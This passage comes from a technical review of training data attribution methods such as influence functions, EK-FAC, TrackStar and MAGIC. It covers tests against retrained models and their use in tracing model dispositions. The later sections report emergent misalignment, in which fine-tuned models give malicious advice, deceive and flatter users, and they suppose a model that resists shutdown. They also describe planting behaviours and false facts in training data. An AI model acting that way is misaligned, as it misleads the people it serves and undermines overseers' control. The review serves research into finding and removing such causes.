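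**K-FAC**, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, exploits the structure of a network's layers. When a layer multiplies its inputs $a$ by a matrix of weights, the gradient of those weights for one token is the product of two much shorter lists of numbers, $a$ and the gradient $s$ of the layer's outputs. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and assumes that $a$ and $s$ vary independently, so that

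$$G_{\text{layer}}=\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes ss^\top\big]\approx \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[ss^\top]=U\otimes V.$$

The Kronecker product $U\otimes V$ is a large matrix built by multiplying each entry of $U$ by the whole of $V$, and its inverse is $U^{-1}\otimes V^{-1}$. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its exact curvature matrix would hold $4.5\times10^{15}$ numbers, while $U$ and $V$ together hold 285 million.

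**EK-FAC** corrects this approximation by keeping the principal directions of $U$ and $V$ but remeasuring the curvature along each combined direction as the average squared size of the gradients along that direction. For the layer just described, the correction requires storing another 67 million numbers, which brings the total to 5.25 times the number of weights in the layer. To fit the approximation, one runs the model on a sample of text, draws the next tokens from the model's own predictions instead of the text, and collects the resulting gradients. The first pass over the sample fits $U$ and $V$, and the second fits the correction. Every query then reuses the result.

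Grosse and colleagues adapted EK-FAC to transformers and applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters, though only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of the weights. In their tests on small networks and the 810-million-parameter model, it matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA and was far faster with several queries. They did not compare it with retraining, which would have taken too much compute. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) argues that EK-FAC should have a significantly smaller error than LiSSA for large models, but the proof assumes that EK-FAC's principal directions are exact and only its amounts of curvature are wrong. The independence assumption does not guarantee that the directions are exact. The correction that EK-FAC adds to K-FAC may also matter little, since Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear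 benefit from it and used plain K-FAC.

Computing a training gradient for every sequence in the pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues first tried a keyword search that reduced the corpus to 10,000 candidates per query, but a search for shared words can discard documents that affect a model through their ideas. Their second method processed many queries in a single pass over the data. They compressed each query's gradient so that hundreds fit in memory, then compared each training gradient with all of them as soon as they had computed it. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the corpus.

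**TrackStar** instead compresses the training gradients and stores them in an index. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, map each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers in a way that roughly preserves dot products. They approximate the curvature with the correlations among the entries of these compressed gradients. A query can then be scored against every example in the index without a keyword search. They applied the method to models with up to 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 365 million passages (160 billion tokens). If each compressed gradient had 65,536 entries of two bytes each, the index would occupy about 48 terabytes.

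| Method | Stand-in for the curvature | What one stores | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | None | Query gradients, or an index of compressed training gradients | One to score, for each checkpoint |
| K-FAC | $U\otimes V$ for each layer | Two matrices per layer | One to fit, one to score |
| EK-FAC | The same, with the curvature measured again along each direction | Principal directions, plus one number per weight | Two to fit, one to score |
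| TrackStar | Correlations among compressed gradients | An index of all compressed gradients, plus the correlations | One to build the index, one to fit |

In practice, researchers often fit and score on a sample. Sindlinger and colleagues drew 5 million sentences. They also followed TrackStar in scaling every gradient to the same length, so that a few unusually large ones would not dominate every ranking. But a gradient's length is part of the predicted effect, so the scaled scores rank documents but no longer estimate how much the behaviour would change. Experiments have so far given mixed results on whether any of these rankings match what happens in models retrained without the data.

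### Learning from many retrained models

Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoid gradients by training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting a function that predicts behaviour from the subset. The simplest such function is linear:

$$\hat f(w)=\beta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is 1 if the subset includes example $i$ and 0 if it does not. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score for that example.

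With the four numbers from before, every pair that includes the 5 has a mean of 3 and every other pair has a mean of 1, so the 5 gets a coefficient of 2 relative to the other numbers. With subsets of three, the means are 2⅓ and 1, so the coefficient is 1⅓. Unlike an influence function, a datamodel can capture the effect of removing a large share of the data, but its scores depend on how large that share is.

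The method makes no assumption about minima or curvature, and it works with several training stages because each run includes them all. However, it requires retraining the model many times. Training Tice and colleagues' model a hundred times would take about two million H100 hours, and estimating separate coefficients for millions of documents would require far more runs. The method could be practical for estimating the effects of ten or twenty large groups of documents on a small model.

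The usual test of accuracy, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), also comes from work on datamodels. Researchers remove random subsets of a fixed size from the training data, retrain without each one, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual behaviour. A score of 1 means that the method ranked the subsets correctly, and a score of 0 is no better than chance. The test is limited for questions about dispositions because removing a random 1% of a corpus removes only about 1% of, for example, its stories about deceptive machines. A good score therefore does not show that the method can predict the effect of removing all of them.

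TRAK, a method from 2023, was designed to make similar predictions with far fewer models. It treats a trained network's output as linear in its parameters, which reduces the problem to a simple regression on compressed gradients. It then averages the results over $k$ models, which requires $k(N+n)$ gradients for $N$ training examples and $n$ queries. More recent work mostly uses TRAK as a baseline for methods that follow the training run.

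### Differentiating through the training run

Influence functions don't account for when a model saw an example during training. If a model trains first on web pages and then on conversations, the formula treats both as one dataset and assumes that the final parameters are optimal for all of it. But the model partly forgets the web pages while it trains on the conversations. Unrolled differentiation solves this by tracking an example's effect through every later training step.

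Suppose $z_m$ appears once, at step $k$, in a batch of $B$ examples. Leaving it out changes the parameters immediately by $\tfrac{\eta_k}{B}\nabla\ell(z_m,\theta_k)$. Each later step $j$ multiplies a small difference in the parameters by $I-\eta_jH_j$, where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. After $T$ steps of plain gradient descent the difference is therefore approximately

$$\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\nabla\ell(z_m,\theta_k).$$

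Each factor shrinks the difference in directions where the loss curves upwards, as long as the learning rate is not too large, and enlarges it in directions where the loss curves downwards. The shrinking causes forgetting. The calculation doesn't require training to reach a minimum of the loss or the Hessian to be inverted, but it does require the parameters from every training step.

SOURCE, the method that *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduced in 2024, makes do with a few checkpoints, six in its experiments. It divides training into segments and, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) puts the assumption, takes the curvature and gradients within each segment to be stationary and independent. If the curvature $H$ and the gradient of $z_m$ stay the same for $K$ steps of gradient descent on the full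 dataset, the separate effects add up to

$$\frac1N\,\big(I-(I-\eta H)^K\big)\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_m).$$

As $K$ grows, the term $(I-\eta H)^K$ approaches zero, leaving the ordinary influence formula. In the one-parameter example with a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps give a change of −0.49 instead of −0.75, because they produce only 65% of the full effect.

The segments can coincide with training stages, so SOURCE can estimate how a pretraining document affects a model after fine-tuning. In tests on regression, classification and language modelling, it predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods did, and its advantage was clearest for models that had not converged or had trained in several stages. It takes more compute than a single influence calculation because it estimates the curvature separately for each segment.

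*MAGIC*, by Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, gives every training example a weight, normally 1, and computes the exact derivative of the final behaviour with respect to all the weights. The algorithm starts from the gradient of the behaviour at the last training step and works backwards. At each step it records how much that batch's example weights contributed, then converts the gradient into one for the step before. The resulting set of derivatives is called a metagradient. To predict the effect of removing any subset, one adds up the derivatives for its members and reverses the sign.

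Working backwards requires the intermediate states in reverse order, but storing them all would take too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that saves only a small number of checkpoints. *GUILD* (2026), a study of imitation learning, explains that REPLAY rebuilds any state between checkpoints by repeating the updates since the last one. For a run of $T$ steps, REPLAY takes about $T+T\log T$ steps of computation, and in practice 3 to 5 times as long as training the model.

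When 1% of the data is removed at random, *MAGIC* reports an LDS of 0.96 for a small image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods. For a 2-billion-parameter language model that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned on instructions, the LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. Their method also predicted the sizes of the changes correctly, whereas the other two were off by orders of magnitude. Its accuracy fell as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, as expected of a linear approximation. The comparison puts the older methods at some disadvantage, because they aim to predict an average over seeds and the test uses a single fixed seed.

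For a single query on the image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC needs another backward pass through the training run for each additional query, while the total compute for the other two methods hardly changes. One MAGIC query takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training, so a query on the model of Tice and colleagues would take 60,000 to 100,000 H100 hours. Removing one suspected group of documents and retraining would take 20,000 H100 hours. MAGIC would therefore make sense only for comparing many possible groups.

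A disposition does not need a separate query for every test question, because the average over all the questions can serve as the behaviour measure. This works because one backward trip can handle any weighted combination of queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to estimate the scores for each query separately from a small number of well-chosen combinations. One version of the method tries to reproduce the scores themselves, and another tries to predict the order of retraining results. Each did better on its own objective than the alternatives tested, for an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model.

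MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight must not change the outcome erratically. Ordinary training procedures often are not smooth. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps before starting the calculation, but the scores then leave out everything the model learned in those steps.

The length of a pretraining run is a more serious obstacle. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic and tested MAGIC against retraining. When they differentiated backward through a run of 30,518 steps, the gradient for their 86-million-parameter model grew by 0.4 to 0.5% at every step. This growth compounded to a factor of more than $10^{52}$ over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the gradient stopped the overflow, but the resulting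 scores were close to useless, with an LDS of about 0.2. MAGIC worked well over windows of 100 steps in a 152-million-parameter model, with an LDS between 0.86 and 0.99. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took almost 700,000 steps, so for now exact differentiation looks better suited to fine-tuning or short stretches of pretraining.

### One model or the average of many

Random variation between runs limits how accurate a prediction can be. If $\hat f$ is the prediction and $f$ the outcome, the expected squared error is

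$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

A better method reduces only the first term. MAGIC makes the second term zero by fixing the seed, so estimating the average effect across seeds requires repeating the calculation for several of them, with another training run and another metagradient each time.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as producing a distribution of possible models. They show that influence functions arise in this framework as a limit of unrolled differentiation, without assuming that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum. This justifies the formula better than its original derivation did, and suggests that an influence score may be more informative about the distribution of possible models than about the particular model being studied. Because the result concerns a limit, it does not guarantee that EK-FAC or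 any other approximation will be accurate for a training run of ordinary length.

Lee and colleagues scored the influence of the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and found rank correlations between the runs of only −0.01 to 0.09. A list of the most influential blocks for one model was therefore almost useless for another. However, the kinds of data that produced extreme scores were the same from run to run. Worked arithmetic examples and simple number facts were more than twice as common in both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the corpus overall.

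The helpful and harmful scores for worked examples largely cancelled, so adding them up would have suggested that the group made little difference. Lee and colleagues then removed all the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, in three runs with different seeds. The models solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when the same amount of randomly chosen data was removed instead. Part of that loss may be due to the format, which only the worked examples shared with the test.

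## Checking influence scores against models retrained without the data

In a known-answer test, researchers evaluate an attribution method on a behaviour whose source in the training data they already know. To establish that source, they remove all the training data that have some property, retrain, and confirm that the new model lacks the corresponding behaviour. Then they apply the attribution method to the original model and see whether it ranks the removed data near the top.

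Sindlinger and colleagues ran what they describe as the first systematic test of this kind on pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models with up to 356 million parameters on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and tried to trace grammar and factual knowledge.

### How the test works

Take reflexives, which are words such as "himself". The experimenters removed every sentence that contained one, and so divided the corpus into the removed sentences $D_X$ and a remainder $D_{\text{base}}$. They trained a full model on both parts and a filtered model on the remainder, from the same starting weights. They then gave both models pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" ($s^+$) and "The boy hurt herself" ($s^-$). They treated a pair as attributable to the removed sentences if only the full model preferred the correct version:

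$$\log p_{\text{full}}(s^+)>\log p_{\text{full}}(s^-),\qquad \log p_{\text{filtered}}(s^+)\le\log p_{\text{filtered}}(s^-).$$

For each attributable pair, they scored a sample of training sentences $z$ by the influence contrast

$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-).$$

A training sentence that is only about boys or injuries should influence both versions roughly equally, so the subtraction should cancel its effect. The final measure is precision at ten, the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that come from $D_X$.

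They compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC with a word-matching formula called BM25, which search engines have used since the 1990s. BM25 does not use the model at all. It scores a document $d$ against a query $q$ by the words they share:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{idf}(w)\,\frac{n_w(k+1)}{n_w+k\,(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar L)}.$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in $d$, $\text{idf}(w)$ is larger for rarer words, $|d|/\bar L$ is the document's length relative to the average, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. An attribution method that does no better than this formula isn't worth the extra computation.

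### Results for grammar

The table gives the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each pattern had 1,000 test pairs, except the one for "anymore" and similar words, which had 100.

| Pattern (correct / incorrect) | Accuracy, full → filtered | Attributable pairs | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98% → 91% | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
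| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% → 54% | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59% → 45% | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75% → 50% | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC had the highest precision on all four patterns, but its precision ranged from 30% to 86%. The 86% is based on only 69 pairs, because the filtered model still got most of the "there are" pairs right. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the pattern is easy to learn and that their filter missed some examples. They checked a sample by hand and found that the filter had caught 78% of the relevant sentences.

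BM25 reached 100% on reflexives, matched the best attribution method on the "which" questions, and did worse on the other two patterns. The two reflexive test sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so the BM25 contrast ranks sentences containing "himself" first. The perfect score was to be expected, because the filter had defined $D_X$ as the sentences containing such words.

The retraining comparison used to check influence scores also contains some errors. On reflexives, the full model got 354 pairs right that the filtered model got wrong, but the reverse was true for 103 pairs, which Sindlinger and colleagues cannot explain. If those 103 reflect chance differences between two training runs, a similar number of the 354 probably do too, and the removed sentences are not why the full model got them right.

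The results for models trained on less data also suggest that precision at ten partly measures resemblance instead of causation. K-FAC's precision on reflexives was considerably higher in these models, but at 68 million tokens the filtered model scored 62% on reflexives and the full model 58%. The scores could evidently identify sentences with the right property even when those sentences had not measurably improved the model's accuracy.

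The exact figures depend on how the test sentences are scored. Using the average log-probability per token instead of the total raised K-FAC's precision on reflexives from 30% to 46%. It lowered K-FAC's precision on "anymore" and similar words from 51% to 28%, though only eight attributable pairs remained there. The order of the three methods stayed the same.

### Influential without the property

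Seven in ten of the sentences K-FAC ranked highest for reflexives contained no reflexive, but many contained related evidence. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could support "The boy hurt himself", because it also links a boy with a masculine pronoun. Across the four patterns, Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the highly ranked sentences outside $D_X$ contained a partial cue of this kind, such as a negation without a word like "anymore".

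These sentences count as errors, but the method may have been right about them. The retraining shows that the model needed the removed sentences to get certain pairs right, but other sentences may also have contributed. If removing sentences about boys and their knees would also lower the probability of "himself", then those sentences are influential in the sense the formula measures. Testing this would require removing the partial cues as well and training a third model, which the study did not do. A low precision score is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it appears, and a search for the documents behind a disposition should not discard a highly ranked document because it lacks the expected content.

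For reflexives and for words like "anymore", ranking by the correct sentence alone gave much worse results than ranking by the contrast between the correct and incorrect sentences. Someone tracing deception would likewise have reason to compare the influence on a deceptive reply with the influence on an honest reply to the same prompt. But two such replies usually differ in more than their honesty, so subtracting one influence from the other would cancel less of the irrelevant material than it does for sentences that differ by one word.

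### Results for facts

For the test on facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", each with three wordings and 5 to 60 candidate answers. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in all three wordings. They considered only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences, then removed every sentence that named both. If a name occurred in fewer than 30,000 sentences, they removed all of those sentences too.

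The full models had learned only 18.8% of these facts in the main corpus and 20.5% in a second corpus taken from Wikipedia. Removing the sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 9.1 points in a smaller model trained on 1.3 billion tokens. A larger corpus may give more indirect support for each fact, which could explain the difference, but the two models were tested on different sets of facts. Only 52 facts in the main corpus and 261 in Wikipedia passed the test for being attributable to the removed sentences.

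TrackStar had the highest precision at ten for these facts, at 35% in the main corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. Both figures are far better than chance, since sentences naming both entities were a tiny part of the five million ranked. But most of the top ten sentences still did not state the fact. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences K-FAC retrieved named only one of the two entities and 19% named both.

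Part of this result comes from the scoring rules. A sentence naming only one entity counted as a miss even if the filter had removed it because it supported the fact. Also, 22% of the choices were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. The rest may be real influence. A model that has often read "Paris" is more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a capital, and sentences that only mention the city would contribute to this tendency.

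BM25 did worse than the attribution methods on facts, but the comparison was unfair to it. The correct and incorrect statements differ only in the answer, so contrasting them removes shared words like "Paris" from the query and leaves BM25 searching only for "France" instead of "Germany". Its results improved substantially when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

### How far these results extend

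Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed. They also ranked only five million of the 146 million sentences, so the sample probably missed the most influential sentences for many test items. The compute required explains part of this, although the whole study, including failed runs, took only 1,730 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what one run of Tice and colleagues' model took. The study did not test the methods that differentiate through the training run.

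Even small differences in implementation changed the rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the query gradients, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* does, for 16 test pairs per pattern. The resulting rankings had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from K-FAC with compressed training gradients, though precision at ten differed by no more than six points. Two versions of one method can find similar kinds of sentences but rank individual sentences differently.

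Larger models might give different results, since both Grosse and colleagues and Laura Ruis and colleagues found that influence scores pick out more abstract similarities as models grow, but the evidence from larger models on facts is not encouraging. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which focuses on an 8-billion-parameter model, Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to score every passage in the corpus, so it could not miss a passage because of sampling. Sindlinger and colleagues report that TrackStar was still worse than BM25 at finding passages that state a given fact. They also report that Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and found a document supporting the fact among the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of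 cases.

Ruis and colleagues argue that reasoning draws on documents that show how to do something. If so, a worked example of one calculation could help a model with a different one, even though the example doesn't contain the answer. This is plausible, and it would explain why searches for the answer itself find little. But neither of these studies isolated the property it was tracing, so a highly ranked document that looks irrelevant may have influenced the model in an unexpected way, or its ranking may be wrong.

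### Removing the highest-ranked examples

A more direct check is to remove the examples that a method ranks highest, retrain, and measure how much the behaviour changes. This check needs no assumption about what influential data looks like. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for attribution methods, applied it to fine-tuned models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

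In one experiment, the training set contained ten supporting examples for each of 285 facts, plus thousands of irrelevant ones. The table compares BM25 with LESS, a form of gradient similarity that rescales the gradients using optimiser statistics. The middle columns give the share of supporting examples each method placed in its top 50. The last columns give the share of facts the model still produced after the experimenters removed each method's top ten examples and retrained.

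| Model | Found by BM25 | Found by LESS | Facts left after BM25 removal | Facts left after LESS removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78% | 17% | 49% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 86% | 17% | 36% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 4% | 39% | 29% |

BM25 was far better at finding the examples that state a fact, but removing the examples LESS chose hurt the model's answers more. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods can identify the data that influence a model even when they rank the supporting evidence poorly. LESS may instead have chosen examples that taught the model how to answer this type of question, so that removing them hurt its answers in general. Ruling that out would require showing that the retrained models still did well on other facts. In either case, precision against an answer key does not measure the effect of removing examples, so a question about removal should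 be answered by measuring that effect.

Jiao and colleagues suspected that shared wording gave BM25 its advantage in finding evidence, so they built another test around false facts. They changed some correct answers in the training data to false ones, such as "Italy" to "Canada", and looked for the examples that made the model repeat the error. On this test, gradient similarity found the altered examples better than BM25 in all three models, and removing the examples it ranked highest also reduced the error rate more. After ten examples per altered name were removed, Llama 3.1 8B still gave the false answer on 1% of the test questions when the examples were selected by gradient similarity, compared with 23% for LESS and 27% for BM25.

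These tests used only questions on which the original model had given the false answer five times out of five. Because this selects for extreme results, a new model would probably repeat the error less often even if it trained on exactly the same data. The comparison includes no run with ten random examples removed, so it shows how the methods differ but not how much removing the chosen examples reduced the error rate.

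In a third experiment, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 harmful replies into 10,000 harmless conversations. They measured how well each method separated the two by the area under the precision-recall curve, the usual measure, which has a maximum of 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, LESS scored 0.63 and representation similarity, which takes little compute and compares the model's internal activations on two texts, scored 0.99. When they added conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, these scores fell to 0.37 and 0.59. A refusal should make a harmful reply less likely, so the methods were failing to distinguish a text's topic from what it teaches the model. WildGuard, which classifies the text without using the model under study, scored 0.83 before the refusals were added and 0.82 after.

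They then removed each method's 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained the models without the added refusals. Removing the examples chosen by LESS usually made the models safer than removing those chosen by the other methods, but the results were noisy. In one case, representation similarity had identified the harmful examples almost perfectly, yet after their removal the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 74% of a set of harmful requests, up from 60%. Retraining alone can probably move the result by ten points or more, since removing harmful replies is unlikely to have made the model more harmful. If so, the smaller differences between methods mean little.

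### Do influence functions work on language models at all?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples and checked whether the highest-ranked example for a harmful reply was itself harmful. When half of the 40 examples were harmful, the influence methods succeeded at least 82% of the time. With 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, their success rate on Llama 2 was between 0.1% and 7%, compared with 98% for representation similarity. In pretraining data, the examples that gave rise to a disposition would be a far smaller share of the total.

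Most of these experiments assume that the influential examples are of the same kind as the test case. Li and colleagues did train new models in one check, fine-tuning them on each method's highest-ranked examples. The examples chosen by representation similarity gave better results on two of three tasks. This check measures the effect of adding the data, which can differ from the effect of removing it.

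They attribute the failures partly to fine-tuning not reaching a clear minimum, the convergence problem that Bae and colleagues had studied. They also argue that the damping term outweighs the curvature in so many directions that the corrected formula becomes ordinary gradient similarity. This fits their own results, in which the two performed alike. But K-FAC beat gradient similarity on every grammatical pattern that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, so the problem may be specific to the kind of fine-tuning used in the failed tests, which changes only a small number of added parameters.

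Their most basic objection is that changes in parameters do not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the parameters by the same distance, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. This is not a strong argument against influence functions. Parameter changes of the same size can have very different effects if their directions differ, and the formula accounts for direction as well as size by multiplying the estimated parameter change by the gradient of the behaviour.

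The practical conclusion is harder to dismiss, because EK-FAC also did no better than chance in Ilyas and Engstrom's retraining test with a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model. But both studies fine-tuned their models, so neither shows what happens over a full pretraining run.

### Why a disposition may not fit the test

Sindlinger and colleagues state two conditions for a known-answer test. The property must be distinguishable, meaning that a filter can separate data with it from data without it. It must also be independent, meaning that it comes from particular examples rather than emerging from a combination of many others. They chose grammatical patterns that seemed likely to meet both conditions and still found that related sentences played a considerable part.

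Earlier work on grammar shows how independence can fail. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus, and models trained on the rest still learned the construction from related ones. But when Miyu Oba and colleagues (2024) inserted invented words into training data, their models learned how to use the words from direct examples but not from indirect evidence.

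Text that teaches a model to deceive is much harder to filter out than text containing a reflexive pronoun. A rule can find stories about deceptive machines, but a model might also learn deception from spy novels, advice on negotiating, or people explaining online how they hid something from a partner. A filter broad enough to catch all of this would remove a large part of what the model learns about human behaviour. The filtered model would then differ from the original in so many ways that it would be hard to tell what caused a fall in deception. Nadkarni and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with simple facts. They had to replace a large share of the data before their models stopped learning the facts.

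A disposition may also not come from any particular documents. Suppose a model resists shutdown because it learned from some documents that it is an AI system that people can switch off, and from others that characters with goals try to stay alive. None of these documents needs to describe a machine resisting shutdown. If experimenters remove stories about machines resisting shutdown and retrain the model, the behaviour may persist. Retraining would still show the effect of removing those stories, but it would not give the experimenters a known set of responsible documents to check the influence scores against.

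Experimenters can avoid both difficulties by planting a disposition. They write documents that teach a model some unusual behaviour, mix them into the corpus, and check whether the scores identify them, much as Jiao and colleagues did with false facts. The experimenters can filter out exactly the right documents because they wrote them, and they know the behaviour comes from those documents because nothing else in the corpus teaches it. But planted documents are easier to find than the evidence for a natural disposition, which is scattered across millions of ordinary pages. A method that misses planted documents will probably do no better on natural ones, but success with planted documents may not carry over.

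## Using attribution to find the data behind a disposition

Attribution scores have a mixed record of predicting what retraining shows, but they can suggest which data to examine. Developers first choose a quantity that represents the disposition and can be computed from the model's parameters. They score the training examples by their estimated effect on that quantity, read the highest-ranked ones, and hypothesize what those examples teach the model. Then they delete or change the examples, retrain, and measure the disposition again. Retraining is practical when the suspect data are a few thousand fine-tuning examples, so most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning.

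### Choosing what to measure

A count of deceptive answers cannot be differentiated, so it cannot serve as the measure $f(\theta)$ in the influence formula. Researchers use a stand-in.

The simplest proxy for a disposition is the log-probability of one reply that reveals it, $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. But this is a sum over the reply's tokens, and most tokens in a deceptive reply are ordinary words about its subject. Training examples that make those words more likely get high scores whether or not they have anything to do with deception.

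In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a badly behaved model how to take revenge on someone. It recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. The researchers sorted the training examples by theme and added up each theme's influence on the reply. The most influential themes included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

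Subtracting the log-probability of a good reply to the same prompt cancels some of this irrelevant material. Averaging over many prompts helps in a different way, because the topics differ from prompt to prompt while the disposition stays the same. However, averaging does not remove what all the replies have in common, such as being in English or offering advice. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, deal with this by combining the two ideas. They sample ten answers to each of 44 questions and have another language model rate them. If $m_{qj}$ is how misaligned answer $j$ to question $q$ is, and $\bar m_q$ is the average for that question, their measure amounts to

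$$f(\theta)=\sum_{q}\sum_{j}\,(m_{qj}-\bar m_q)\,\log p_\theta(y_{qj}\mid x_q).$$

An answer counts positively if it is worse than the average answer to its question and negatively if it is better. Reinforcement learning uses the same technique to estimate how the average rating would change with the parameters, so this measure stays close to the rate that developers care about.

Kowal and colleagues replace the reply with an internal concept. While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction $v$ in the space of these activations that corresponds to a trait, for example by comparing the activations on malicious and ordinary answers. The measure is then how far the activations at layer $\ell$ point in that direction,

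$$f_v(\theta)=v^{\top}a_\ell(x;\theta),$$

and putting it into the influence formula gives what they call Concept Influence. In the revenge example, the leading themes became slavery and racial oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. These look far more relevant, but the improvement is partly built in: a search aimed at an "evil" direction will tend to return evil-looking text. Only retraining can show whether that text was responsible.

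Concept Influence is as slow as an ordinary influence calculation, but Kowal and colleagues derive two cheaper scores from it. If one ignores both the curvature and the way the test prompt interacts with the training example, what remains is the product of $v$ and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. They argue, rather loosely, that this gradient reflects the difference between the training reply $y$ and the reply $y'$ that the model would have given by itself. The result is the projection difference,

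$$v^{\top}\big[a_\ell(x,y)-a_\ell(x,y')\big].$$

Dropping the second term leaves the vector filter, $v^{\top}a_\ell(x,y)$, which measures only how strongly the example expresses the concept. It can give a high score to an example even when the model would already have answered that way and so learns nothing from it. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The Concept Influence time excludes fitting the curvature.

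### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile views in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, did not change in this way. This spread from narrow to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by training on bad medical advice and several other kinds of data.

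Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that a model already has internal representations of different characters, or personas, from its earlier training. A malicious character would be likely to write insecure code without warning the user, so training on such code strengthens that character, which then appears in other contexts. The researchers found features in the model's activations that predicted the misalignment, and could increase or reduce it by intervening on those features.

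Emergent misalignment is a good test case for attribution because the disposition is broad, the data that produced it are known, and retraining takes little compute. It is also an easier problem than the one developers usually face, because the experimenters already know which few thousand examples to search and only have to work out which of them matter most.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets: inflammatory political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school math problems. Half of each dataset was normal answers. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. The researchers ranked every training example, removed either the top or the bottom of the ranking, and retrained the models.

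Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait, while training on only the top 10 to 20% could make a model more evil than training on everything. Training on the full insecure code dataset produced an evil score of about 1, and training on the best selection from it produced a score roughly ten times as high. Kowal and colleagues report that Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset and for both traits, although they claim only comparable performance in their abstract. Both methods started from the fine-tuned model's own worst answers, and using five answers instead of one made little difference, so the advantage probably came from the concept direction and not from averaging.

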